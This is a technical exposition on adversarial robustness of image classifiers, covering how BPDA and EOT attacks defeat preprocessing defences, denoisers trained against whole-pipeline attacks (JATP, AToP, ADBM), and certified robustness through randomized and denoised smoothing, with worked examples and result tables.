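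At a budget of 4/255, BPDA cut Pixel Deflection's accuracy to 0%. Targeted attacks succeeded 97% of the time, even though Athalye and Carlini counted a success only if the randomised defence gave the chosen label in nine runs out of ten.

The identity isn't always a good substitute. In the two-pixel example, it would give the attacker the gradient (3, 1) at every step, and the projection would cancel the resulting perturbation, so the attack would fail even though a harmful perturbation exists. A failed BPDA attack may therefore mean only that the attacker chose the wrong substitute.

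*Obfuscated Gradients* used another substitute against thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones for a classifier trained on such rows. The attack replaced each sharp jump from zero to one with a gradual ramp on the backward pass. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, it reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the attack designed by the defence's inventors.

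BPDA also works when a derivative exists but is useless in practice. PixelDefend adjusts a picture over many steps to make it more probable under a generative model. Its designers dismissed an end-to-end attack because the gradient would vanish over so many steps. Diffusion models present the same difficulty. The designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255, but BPDA with the identity as the substitute cut this to 9%.

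### Averaging over a random defence

A defender can also add randomness to the denoising step, so that it computes a different function on each run. A perturbation computed from the gradient of one random draw is fitted to that draw and may fail on the next.

The standard answer came from a different problem. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted to make physical objects that fool a classifier from any angle and in any light. They treated each viewpoint as a random transformation t of the input and optimised the average result over all of them, a method they called expectation over transformation (EOT). The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from n random draws:

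$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)),\,y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),\,y)$$

Athalye and colleagues used EOT to design the surface pattern of a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice.

The runner-up in the 2017 competition resized each picture and padded its edges by random amounts before classifying it. Its designers had tested an attack on a small fixed set of resizing patterns and thought attacking a larger set was computationally impossible. *Obfuscated Gradients* instead sampled new patterns throughout the attack. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0% at about 8/255, even when the attack had to succeed ten times out of ten. Uesato and colleagues got a similar drop, from 36% to 1%, at only 2/255. Neither test included the adversarially trained classifier that the competition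 entry also used.

Attacking some front ends requires both approximating the gradient and averaging it over random draws. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and fills the gaps with a reconstruction method that has no convenient derivative. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) first repeated the ME-Net designers' BPDA attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which left 35% accuracy. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random draws at each step, accuracy fell to 15%.

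Tramèr and colleagues then investigated where the remaining 15% accuracy came from. ME-Net trains its classifier on reconstructed images instead of using a frozen one. When they removed the front end and attacked this classifier directly, they still couldn't push its accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining accuracy therefore seems to come from the classifier's training, and a defender who keeps an existing classifier fixed would not get that benefit.

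### Adaptive tests that are too weak

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen from leading conferences and, using only well-known tools, reduced the accuracy of every one below what had been claimed. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues recommend designing a new attack for each defence and including the whole defence in it, especially any preprocessing.

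Mixup Inference shows how an adaptive test can overestimate a defence's robustness. The defence blends the input image with a series of other images and averages the classifier's outputs. Its designers attacked each blend separately and averaged the resulting perturbations, which left accuracy at about 57%. This attack was weak because averaging perturbations that fail individually usually produces another that fails. Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient through the complete blending process at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same classifier without the defence.

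An attack's results can show that it is broken. An attacker with the weights can do anything that an attacker without them can, so if transferred attacks do more damage than gradient attacks, the gradient attack isn't working. An attacker with no limit on the perturbation can replace the whole picture, so a success rate below 100% is also a sign of a broken attack. *Obfuscated Gradients* gives the example of Defense-GAN, whose designers ran an attack with no such limit and fooled the most vulnerable version only 30% of the time.

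Reviewers can still miss such signs. In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted a defence called SABRE. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced SABRE's apparent robustness to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced its robust accuracy to 0%. SABRE's designers released three successive revisions, and Carlini broke each with a similarly small change. For the last, he added a minus sign to one of the attack's settings.

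Some defences retain accuracy under stronger attacks. Uesato and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained classifier on CIFAR-10, which kept 47% accuracy under a gradient attack at 8/255. Only 0.2% of pictures were classified correctly under the gradient attack but not under SPSA, which would have exposed a hidden gradient problem.

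## Training the denoiser against attacks on the whole pipeline

Liao and colleagues trained the guided denoiser on a fixed set of attacks that were computed without taking the denoiser into account, so its training included no perturbations aimed at its own weaknesses. The direct remedy is to attack the denoiser and classifier together during training, and to compute new attacks as the denoiser changes.

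### The objective with the classifier fixed

This is adversarial training applied to the pipeline, with the denoiser's weights θ as the only ones that training can change:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(D_\theta(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that most increases the pipeline's loss. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses the denoiser that minimises this worst-case loss, averaged over the training pictures.

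1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and run projected gradient descent on f(D(x)), the chain-rule attack of the previous section, with both networks held still.
2. Pass the attacked pictures through the denoiser and the classifier, and compute the loss against the true labels.
3. Propagate the gradient back through the classifier and into the denoiser's weights, treating δ as a constant.
4. Update the denoiser and leave the classifier alone. The next batch faces attacks on the new denoiser.

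A ten-step attack needs ten forward and backward passes through both networks before the pass that updates the denoiser, so each training step takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. Freezing the classifier saves very little of this, because the gradients still have to be backpropagated through it.

### Denoisers that made robust classifiers weaker

*A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) trains a purifier against an attack on the features computed by VGG, a fixed image network. The attack pushes a picture's features as far as it can from those of the clean picture, and the purifier learns to bring them back. Training used 25,000 unlabelled photographs and took 28 hours on four graphics processors, compared with 52 hours on 128 processors for an adversarially trained classifier. Training involves no target classifier,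 so any classifier placed behind the purifier stays frozen. But the attack's gradient never passes through the purifier, so the inner problem differs from the one in the formula above.

Most of their tests used transferred attacks. The strongest of these fooled the classifier 31.9% of the time with their purifier in front of it, and 82.6% of the time with the guided denoiser. One test attacked the purifier and classifier together, with a random step added before the cleaning. At a budget of 16/255, the defence kept 63.0% accuracy on ImageNet, against 55.7% for an adversarially trained network. The attack was easier to defend against because it had only ten steps, aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label and used BPDA's approximate gradient for the purifier.

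Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested the purifier under stronger attacks in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*. They used a CIFAR-10 classifier that had already gone through adversarial training and a 40-step attack at 8/255. Under attack, the classifier's accuracy was 43.3% with nothing in front of it, 13.7% with a smaller version of Naseer and colleagues' purifier, and 7.9% with the guided denoiser. Zhou and colleagues call this drop the robustness degradation effect. In one set of examples, the attacked pictures were an average distance of 7.51 from the originals and the denoised ones 18.68, so the attack had made the denoiser enlarge the perturbation.

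Retraining two older denoisers on whole-pipeline attacks helped but didn't remove the effect. Zhou and colleagues' method, JATP, therefore also changes the loss. Its training attack distorts the features inside the pipeline instead of raising the label loss, to avoid the label leaking described earlier. The denoiser's loss has three parts: the classifier's error on the true label, the difference between the features of the clean and attacked pictures after denoising, and the pixel distance from the clean picture.

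JATP scored 41.7% on the test above, far better than the other denoisers but below the bare classifier's 43.3%. Zhou and colleagues had trained the denoiser with a different classifier. On that classifier, accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, was 44.1% without JATP and 43.3% with it, so poor transfer doesn't explain the shortfall. Even a variant that trained a classifier and denoiser together, then moved the denoiser in front of the classifier tested above, reached only 43.9%.

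These classifiers were all robust already, and a defender with a robust classifier hardly needs a denoiser. It is more useful to know whether this kind of training can protect an ordinary classifier.

### Fine-tuning a generative model

*Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts a purifier in front of ordinary, frozen classifiers. The purifier starts as a network already trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. The defence usually adds Gaussian noise to the picture, then deletes random patches covering about a quarter of it, and the network reconstructs the picture. Fine-tuning adds the classifier's loss on attacked pictures, weighted by 0.1, to the network's original loss. In the formula, the attack maximises the classifier's loss over the whole pipeline, but in practice it is the single-step fast gradient sign method.

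The results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show a known danger of single-step training. They come from a small classifier, before and after fine-tuning.

| Random change to the picture | Fine-tuned | Clean | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted patches | No | 93.4% | 16.6% | 0.0% |
| Deleted patches | Yes | 93.4% | 92.0% | 36.7% |
| Noise and deleted patches | No | 84.2% | 55.1% | 70.9% |
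| Noise and deleted patches | Yes | 90.0% | 89.8% | 84.6% |

With deleted patches alone, the fine-tuned purifier almost completely undoes the attack it trained on but loses 55 points of accuracy under a longer one. The apparent improvement from adding noise is doubtful, because in the third row twenty attack steps do less damage than one, which shouldn't happen with a working attack. Lin and colleagues ran these tests using BPDA with the identity as its substitute, and the noise probably makes its approximate gradient unreliable. If so, the 84.6% is too high by an unknown amount.

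Lin and colleagues' headline result uses AutoAttack with averaging over random draws. On a larger classifier, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 59.6% to 72.9%, above the 65.2% of the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size in their comparison. This figure is also questionable, because AutoAttack can be weaker than plain projected gradient descent against a randomised purifier. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran both attacks against another such purifier, with exact gradients and 20 draws per step. Accuracy was 62.7% under AutoAttack but 42.2% under projected gradient descent. They suspect that the randomness disrupts AutoAttack's automatic choice of step size. Lin and colleagues' lead of about eight points over adversarial training is much smaller than this twenty-point gap, so it is weak evidence that the purifier is the better defence.

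### Teaching a diffusion model to remove the attack

Li and colleagues tested DiffPure this way. DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to a picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it. That model was trained only to generate pictures, without any attacks in its training. Their own method, ADBM, fine-tunes such a model against attacks on the pipeline.

The change is easiest to see at the noise level where cleaning starts. The noisy version of an attacked picture x + δ is

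$$x_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;\eta$$

where η is Gaussian noise and ᾱ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture survives. An ordinary diffusion model predicts η. If it predicts η perfectly, subtracting the noise and rescaling gives back x + δ, with the attack intact. ADBM trains the network to predict this instead:

$$\eta + \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}}\;\delta$$

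Subtracting that leaves x. At lower noise levels the target contains a smaller share of δ, so the attack fades as the picture gets cleaner.

To find δ, ADBM runs three steps of projected gradient descent through the diffusion model and the frozen classifier. Lin and colleagues had given up on fine-tuning diffusion models because 1,000 images took 144 minutes, compared with 62 seconds for their own purifier. Li and colleagues avoid most of that computation. During training they estimate the clean picture from a single call to the network, and they hold the random noise fixed within each step so the attack needs no averaging. Fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as the original training.

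They then attacked the complete defence using exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 noise draws per step. They tested the adversarially trained classifiers with AutoAttack, which is the stronger test for models without randomness. ADBM and those classifiers had all been trained only on ℓ∞ attacks.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four adversarially trained classifiers | 88.5–93.3% | 64.3–70.7% | 8.3–12.1% | 27.6–32.3% |
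| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Even the weakest of the adversarially trained classifiers beats ADBM by about 17 points against the attack that both were trained on. The gap is wider on a 100-category subset of ImageNet at 4/255, where two adversarially trained classifiers score 47.2% and 50.3% and ADBM scores 25.2%. ADBM does better than the classifiers against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. DiffPure already has most of that advantage without being trained on any attacks, and training against attacks on the whole pipeline adds only 2.5 to 5.5 points, so the breadth of protection comes mainly from the noise and the generative model.

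ADBM looks much better against attackers who can only query the pipeline and don't know it contains a purifier. Under three such attacks on CIFAR-10, it kept 90.7% to 91.5% accuracy, close to its clean score, while the best adversarially trained classifier fell to between 76.3% and 82.1%. Much of this is probably because random noise makes the answers to queries less informative. The noise may also inflate white-box results. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a finding that diffusion purifiers' accuracy drops to 16.8% once the evaluation controls for their randomness.

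Others have built on the same idea. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes a procedure that alternates between attacking a pretrained classifier through the diffusion model and updating only the diffusion model. *DBLP* (2025) also trains a bridge from attacked to clean pictures, chiefly to make purification faster. The figures above for JATP, AToP and ADBM all come from the groups that designed them, not from an outside test like the one Zhou and colleagues ran on the earlier purifier. *FlowPure* (2025) compares its own purifier with several others under attacks on the whole pipeline and finds that none of them is practically viable in that setting.

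### When the denoiser does the classifying

A frozen classifier puts surprisingly little restriction on what the pipeline can compute. Suppose that g is some robust classifier, and that for each category k the defender has one picture p_k which the frozen f labels correctly. A large enough denoiser could run g internally and return the matching picture:

$$D(x) = p_{g(x)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(D(x)) = g(x)$$

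The pipeline is then exactly as robust as g, and f only recovers the label that the denoiser has encoded in its output. So freezing f doesn't, in principle, cap robust accuracy below what adversarial training can achieve. The min-max objective rewards encoding the label as much as denoising, because its loss depends only on the final label. A high score therefore wouldn't prove that the denoiser has learned to denoise.

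The two activities can coincide. In the two-pixel example of the previous section, the classifier's score for a picture on the line was x₁ − x₂, with its boundary at zero, and an attack could move that score by 0.2. Suppose only two genuine pictures exist, one of each label, with scores of 0.15 and −0.45. An attack can lower the first score to −0.05, where f misclassifies the picture, but can raise the second only to −0.25. A denoiser that returns the first picture whenever the score is above −0.15, and the second otherwise, protects both. It restores the original picture perfectly and also moves the decision boundary from 0 to −0.15 without changing f. Each category of real photographs contains countless different pictures, so a denoiser could preserve the category without restoring the original picture.

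There is only indirect evidence about which of these the trained denoisers do. When Zhou and colleagues removed JATP's pixel loss, which penalises differences from the original picture, the main effect was that the denoiser worked less well in front of other classifiers. It had apparently learned signals that suited one classifier in particular. Removing the label loss significantly reduced robustness, so the defence relied partly on information about categories. But JATP never beat the bare classifier, as it should have if the denoiser had become a strong classifier itself.

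AToP gives a stronger hint, because fine-tuning raised its clean accuracy from 84.2% to 90.0% on pictures with noise and missing patches. The purifier must be preserving more of what identifies the category or filling the gaps with content that the classifier associates with the right category, but the accuracy figures don't show which. Lin and colleagues do intend the label loss to have this sort of effect, and say that it keeps the purifier from producing good pictures of the wrong category.

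ADBM gives the denoiser the least opportunity to draw a standard picture of a category instead of restoring the input. It uses the classifier to choose the attack, but the loss that updates the diffusion model measures only how well it predicts the noise and the perturbation, and a denoiser that drew standard pictures would have a very high loss. Using the classifier to choose the attack still helps. When Li and colleagues generated the perturbations from the diffusion model's own loss instead, average accuracy over the three kinds of attack fell from 53.5% to 50.1%, only one point above DiffPure. The fine-tuned model also worked in front of a classifier it hadn't trained with, averaging 52.9%, compared with 53.1% for one trained on that classifier directly. This is evidence against the denoiser encoding the category in a pattern that only one classifier recognises. It doesn't rule out the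 denoiser drawing standard pictures, since most classifiers would recognise a convincing picture of a cat.

A better test would use categories missing from the denoiser's training. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) requires a purifier to preserve the classifier's answers on both familiar and unseen images. A denoiser that only restores images could meet this requirement, but one that redraws every image as one of a fixed list of categories would turn an unfamiliar animal into a familiar one. Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser did protect categories it hadn't trained on, but only against attacks that didn't take the denoiser into account.

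## Denoised smoothing: guarantees from removing Gaussian noise

JATP, AToP and ADBM have only been tested against particular attacks, so a better attack could lower their robust accuracy. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead proves robustness for individual images. The proof comes from randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, and it still holds when a denoiser cleans each copy before the frozen classifier labels it.

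### The vote and its radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn a classifier f into a new one, g, which they call the smoothed classifier. For a picture x, g returns the label that f gives most often when fresh Gaussian noise η is added to x each time:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

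The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value.

Suppose f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "elephant" and the other 10% "cow". Write p_A for the top label's share and p_B for the runner-up's. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer for every picture whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

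The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5, the elephant photograph has a radius of 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The radius would be 1.16 if 99% of the copies had agreed, and 0.13 if only 60% had. No perturbation smaller than the radius can change g's answer.

### Why the guarantee holds for any classifier

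The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and an attack δ shifts the whole cloud by δ. The label that f gives to each point stays the same, so the attack can change the vote only by making some points more common and others rarer.

The proof looks for the classifier that would lose the most votes. Take the elephant again, with two possible labels. All we know about f is that it mislabels at most 10% of the original cloud, so we can put those mistakes wherever they do the most damage. That means choosing the points whose probability rises most when the cloud shifts. At a point z, the ratio of the new probability density to the old one is

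$$\frac{\mu_{x+\delta}(z)}{\mu_{x}(z)} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta^{\top} z}{\sigma^2} + b\Big)$$

where b doesn't depend on z. The ratio increases with the distance of z along the direction of the attack and depends on nothing else. The worst possible classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack and mislabels everything beyond it. For 10% of the original cloud to lie beyond the boundary, it has to be 1.28σ from x, or 0.64.

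Against this classifier, an attack of length 0.3 still leaves 75% of the votes correct. At length 0.64, the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary and the vote is tied. Any other classifier that starts with 90% of the votes correct has at least as many correct votes after an attack of the same length, so the radius holds for all of them. Cohen and colleagues base this step on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart.

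*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gives another proof, which makes the origin of the general formula easier to see. Applying Φ⁻¹ to a label's share of the votes gives a value that an attack of length r can change by at most r/σ. The top label's value can fall by that much while the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2r/σ. Setting 2r/σ equal to the original gap and solving for r gives R.

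Nobody can prove a radius larger than the certified one from p_A and p_B alone, because the flat-boundary classifier fails just beyond it. A particular classifier may still be robust beyond its certified radius. Cohen and colleagues construct one whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, although the formula certifies only a tiny radius.

On a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 97, nearly 200 times a radius of 0.5, but almost all of it is perpendicular to the attack. The proof uses only the component along the attack's direction, which has a standard deviation of 0.25.

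### The denoiser inside the vote

The proof assumes nothing about f, which may even be random. Salman and colleagues can therefore replace it with the whole pipeline:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(D(x+\eta)) = c\big)$$

The noise must be added before the denoiser D for the theorem to apply to D and the classifier f as a single function. The formula for the certified radius R is unchanged, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) confirms that the certificate remains valid.

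The certificate holds even if the denoiser is bad. A bad denoiser leads to more wrong labels among the noisy copies, which lowers p_A and shrinks the radius, possibly to zero. The guarantee also holds if an attacker knows every weight in the denoiser. It doesn't depend on whether the denoiser restores the image or does part of the classifying, which was hard to determine for the denoisers trained on attacks.

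The two-pixel example from earlier shows what a good denoiser adds. The classifier's score was 3x₁ + x₂, and after the denoiser had projected the picture onto the line of genuine pictures, the score became x₁ − x₂. The clean picture scored 0.15 either way. Now add noise with σ = 0.1 to both pixels:

| Pipeline | Spread of the score under noise | Correct votes | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
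| Classifier alone | 0.316 | 68% | 0.047 |
| Denoiser and classifier | 0.141 | 86% | 0.106 |

The denoiser removes the part of the noise that points away from the line, so fewer copies cross the boundary and the radius more than doubles. The adaptive attack that fooled this pipeline changed each pixel by 0.1, an ℓ2 length of 0.141, which is outside the certified radius. In this linear case the radius is exact, meaning that some perturbation just beyond it changes the answer.

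### Counting a finite number of votes

With a neural network, there is no practical way to compute p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many receive that label.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound on p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance that the true value is below it.
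4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh copies because reusing the votes that picked the winner would tend to overstate its support. The radius in step 4 is the earlier formula with p_B set to 1 − p_A, as if all the remaining votes had gone to a single rival. This can only make the radius smaller, and Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually go to one label.

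The number of votes limits the radius even when they all agree. A label with true probability p wins n votes out of n with probability pⁿ. To keep the chance of error at 0.001, the lower bound has to be 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.25, this gives:

| Votes, all for one label | Lower bound on p_A | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 |
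| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 |

Taking a thousand times as many votes increases the largest radius that can be certified by a factor of only about 2.5. Adding more noise increases it in proportion to σ, but makes the pictures harder to classify. For Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier trained with σ = 0.5, the vote was right on 57% of clean pictures, and certified accuracy was 37% at radius 1. It was zero at radius 2, because even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 1.9. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy was 33% at radius 1 and 19% at radius 2.

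Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. A service that needs only the label can use far fewer votes, and with 100 votes each prediction took 0.15 seconds. Prediction abstains when the top label's lead over the second could be due to chance. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Using 10,000 votes instead of 100 raised accuracy only from 65% to 69%, because most of the abstentions with 100 votes were on images that a larger vote would have misclassified.

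### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies to the answer g would give with unlimited votes, not to a single pass through the denoiser and classifier, so someone who skips the vote to save computation has an uncertified denoiser.

An attacker can still do some harm inside the radius. A perturbation slightly shorter than R may reduce the winner's share of the vote to just over half. The ideal answer stays the same, but a service that counts only 100 votes will usually abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the winner keeps a clear lead. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothing as a working defence against query-only attacks and found a major mismatch between the settings that give high certified robustness and those that defeat such attacks while keeping the classifier accurate.

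A certified answer is stable but may still be wrong. Certified accuracy on a test set counts only correct labels, but a deployed system has no true label to check against. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) exploits this by making large but hard-to-notice changes to a picture, so that the certified classifier mislabels it and gives the wrong label a large radius. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the altered picture is outside the original's radius. But a user who treats a large radius as a sign that the label is right would be misled.

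The radius is also an ℓ2 distance, which is hard to compare usefully with the per-pixel budgets used to test most of the earlier denoisers. R would have to be 6.1 to cover every change of up to 4/255 per pixel value on a 224-by-224 image. The largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results is 3, where certified accuracy is 12%.

A different kind of noise is unlikely to fix this. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that if noise certifies a per-pixel budget ε for every possible base classifier, its standard deviation on 99% of the pixel values must grow in proportion to ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values. In large enough images, this noise drowns out the picture. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) concludes that Gaussian noise already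 gives essentially the best possible dependence on d. Smoothing does work for some other norms. Salman and colleagues mention uniform noise for ℓ1 attacks, which would require a denoiser trained on that noise.

The guarantee also has a technical gap, because the proof assumes infinitely precise numbers and computers round. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives an example in which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although a perturbation of length 0.8 changes the answer. The paper also provides a corrected procedure that runs at essentially the same speed. On the image classifiers tested, its certificates were very similar to the usual ones, so the flaw probably has little effect on published accuracy figures. An operator who expects attacks should still use the corrected version.

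### Why a frozen classifier needs the denoiser

Anyone can smooth a pretrained classifier without a denoiser, but the resulting certificates are nearly useless. Cohen and colleagues explain that smoothing adds so much noise that the set of noisy photographs hardly overlaps with the set of clean ones, so training on clean photographs doesn't prepare the classifier for noisy ones.

Salman and colleagues measured this with standard pretrained networks. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 smoothed at the noise level they used for radius 0.5 had 12% accuracy on clean images and 4% certified accuracy at that radius. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed ResNet-110 classified 10% of clean images correctly, the same as random guessing among ten categories.

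Cohen and colleagues train the classifier on noisy pictures, which isn't possible when its weights must stay fixed. An earlier certified defence, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), could place a separate autoencoder in front of a large network without changing the network's structure. But according to Salman and colleagues, that defence also involved fine-tuning the classifier afterwards, and the autoencoder was used mainly to speed up training.

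Removing Gaussian noise is realistic because neighbouring pixels in a photograph share much of their information, while the noise on each is independent. For example, averaging every 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 picture gives a 56-by-56 picture with a quarter of the noise. A trained denoiser can use the same redundancy without losing as much detail. Researchers have long studied this problem, and Salman and colleagues used two existing network designs, DnCNN and MemNet.

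### Two losses for training the denoiser

The usual loss for a denoiser is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the denoised picture and the clean one:

$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(x+\eta) - x \rVert_2^2$$

Training the denoiser to minimise pixel error requires only unlabelled pictures and does not use the classifier. Salman and colleagues found that smoothing certifies far more pictures with this denoiser than without one. Liao and colleagues' pixel-guided denoiser had barely helped, probably because the error it left behind came from an attack, whereas the error left here comes from random noise.

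Still, reconstruction loss treats an error in the background like an error on the elephant's trunk, although the second may matter more to the label. The stability loss uses the classifier to judge the result:

$$L_{\mathrm{Stab}} = \mathbb{E}\,\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(F(D(x+\eta)),\ f(x)\big)$$

Here f(x) is the frozen classifier's label for the clean picture, and F gives its probabilities for all the labels. The cross-entropy ℓ_CE is small when F assigns a high probability to that label after the picture has been noised and denoised. As with Liao and colleagues' high-level losses, training requires the classifier's gradients. A defender who can only query the classifier has to use another model in its place during training.

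The stability loss needs no human labels, but it trains the denoiser to preserve the classifier's mistakes. If f classifies a clean photograph of a wolf as "husky", the denoiser learns to preserve that label, and the vote may then certify the wrong label. Salman and colleagues also tried the true labels as targets and got similar certified accuracy.

"Denoised Smoothing: A Provable Defense for Pretrained Classifiers" combined the two losses by training a denoiser for reconstruction and then fine-tuning it for stability, mainly to save time. On CIFAR-10, one DnCNN denoiser took about 47 minutes of reconstruction training and 19 minutes of fine-tuning on a single graphics processor, while stability training from scratch took almost ten hours. The ImageNet experiments used only the faster, combined method. With ResNet-50 as the classifier, it took nine hours for reconstruction and 42 hours for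 fine-tuning on four processors.

Each denoiser is trained for one noise level, so a defender who wants several values of σ has to train one for each. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) names this as a limitation of denoised smoothing and proposes adapting the classifier instead.

Denoisers trained or fine-tuned for stability certify more pictures than those trained only for reconstruction, but their output looks worse. At σ = 1, for example, the fine-tuned denoiser left strange artefacts in a picture of an elephant, while the reconstruction denoiser's version looked cleaner. The output of Liao and colleagues' logit-guided denoiser also looked worse. With smoothing, the artefacts don't weaken the guarantee, because the classifier's votes already reflect any effect the artefacts have.

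### Results with full access to the classifier

Salman and colleagues compared their pipelines with the same classifiers smoothed without a denoiser, and with classifiers trained on noisy images using Cohen and colleagues' method. Each figure in the table is the best certified accuracy across the noise levels they tried. For the denoiser rows, they trained the denoiser using gradients from the classifier it defends.

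| Pipeline | ℓ2 radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no denoiser | 32% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, with denoiser | 50% | 33% | 20% | 14% | 6% |
| ImageNet, classifier trained on noise | 62% | 52% | 45% | 39% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, no denoiser | 7% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, with denoiser | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, classifier trained on noise | 59% | 45% | 31% | 21% | 13% |

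On CIFAR-10, adding a denoiser to an unchanged classifier works almost as well as training the classifier on noisy images. At radius 0.25, the denoiser raises certified accuracy from 7% to 56%, three points below the classifier trained on noisy images. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, it raises certified accuracy from 4% to 33%, but the gap is 19 points.

Certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25 requires more than 97.7% of the noisy copies to receive the same label. The ImageNet pipeline's vote was right on 60% of clean pictures, but for 27% of all pictures it was right by too small a margin to certify. Some of those pictures may still be safe in practice.

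The noise also reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures, as the 60% shows. At the higher noise level used for radius 1, the pipeline's clean accuracy was 38%, compared with 62% for the classifier trained on noise. The gap in certified accuracy on ImageNet also widens as the noise increases.

Part of the ImageNet gap may come from limited computing power. Salman and colleagues skipped stability training from scratch, which had worked best on CIFAR-10, and used only DnCNN because of memory limits. They also used 10,000 votes per image, while Cohen and colleagues used 100,000. The smaller count matters most near the largest radius it can certify. With σ = 0.25, a certificate at radius 0.75 allows only three dissenting votes out of 10,000, but about 100 out of 100,000, which is more than three times the share.

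The comparison with noise-trained classifiers isn't exact either. Cohen and colleagues reported 49% for ResNet-50 at radius 0.5, not 52%, and they measured it on 500 photographs, so a three-point difference could easily be chance. But sampling error can't explain why denoised smoothing scores 16 to 19 points lower. Salman and colleagues expected better denoisers to narrow this gap, and later work with pretrained diffusion models produced much higher certified accuracy.

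## Pretrained diffusion models as the denoiser

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced Salman and colleagues' purpose-built denoiser with a pretrained diffusion model for generating images. They trained neither the denoiser nor the classifier. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 rose from 33% to 71.1%, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result from any certified method.

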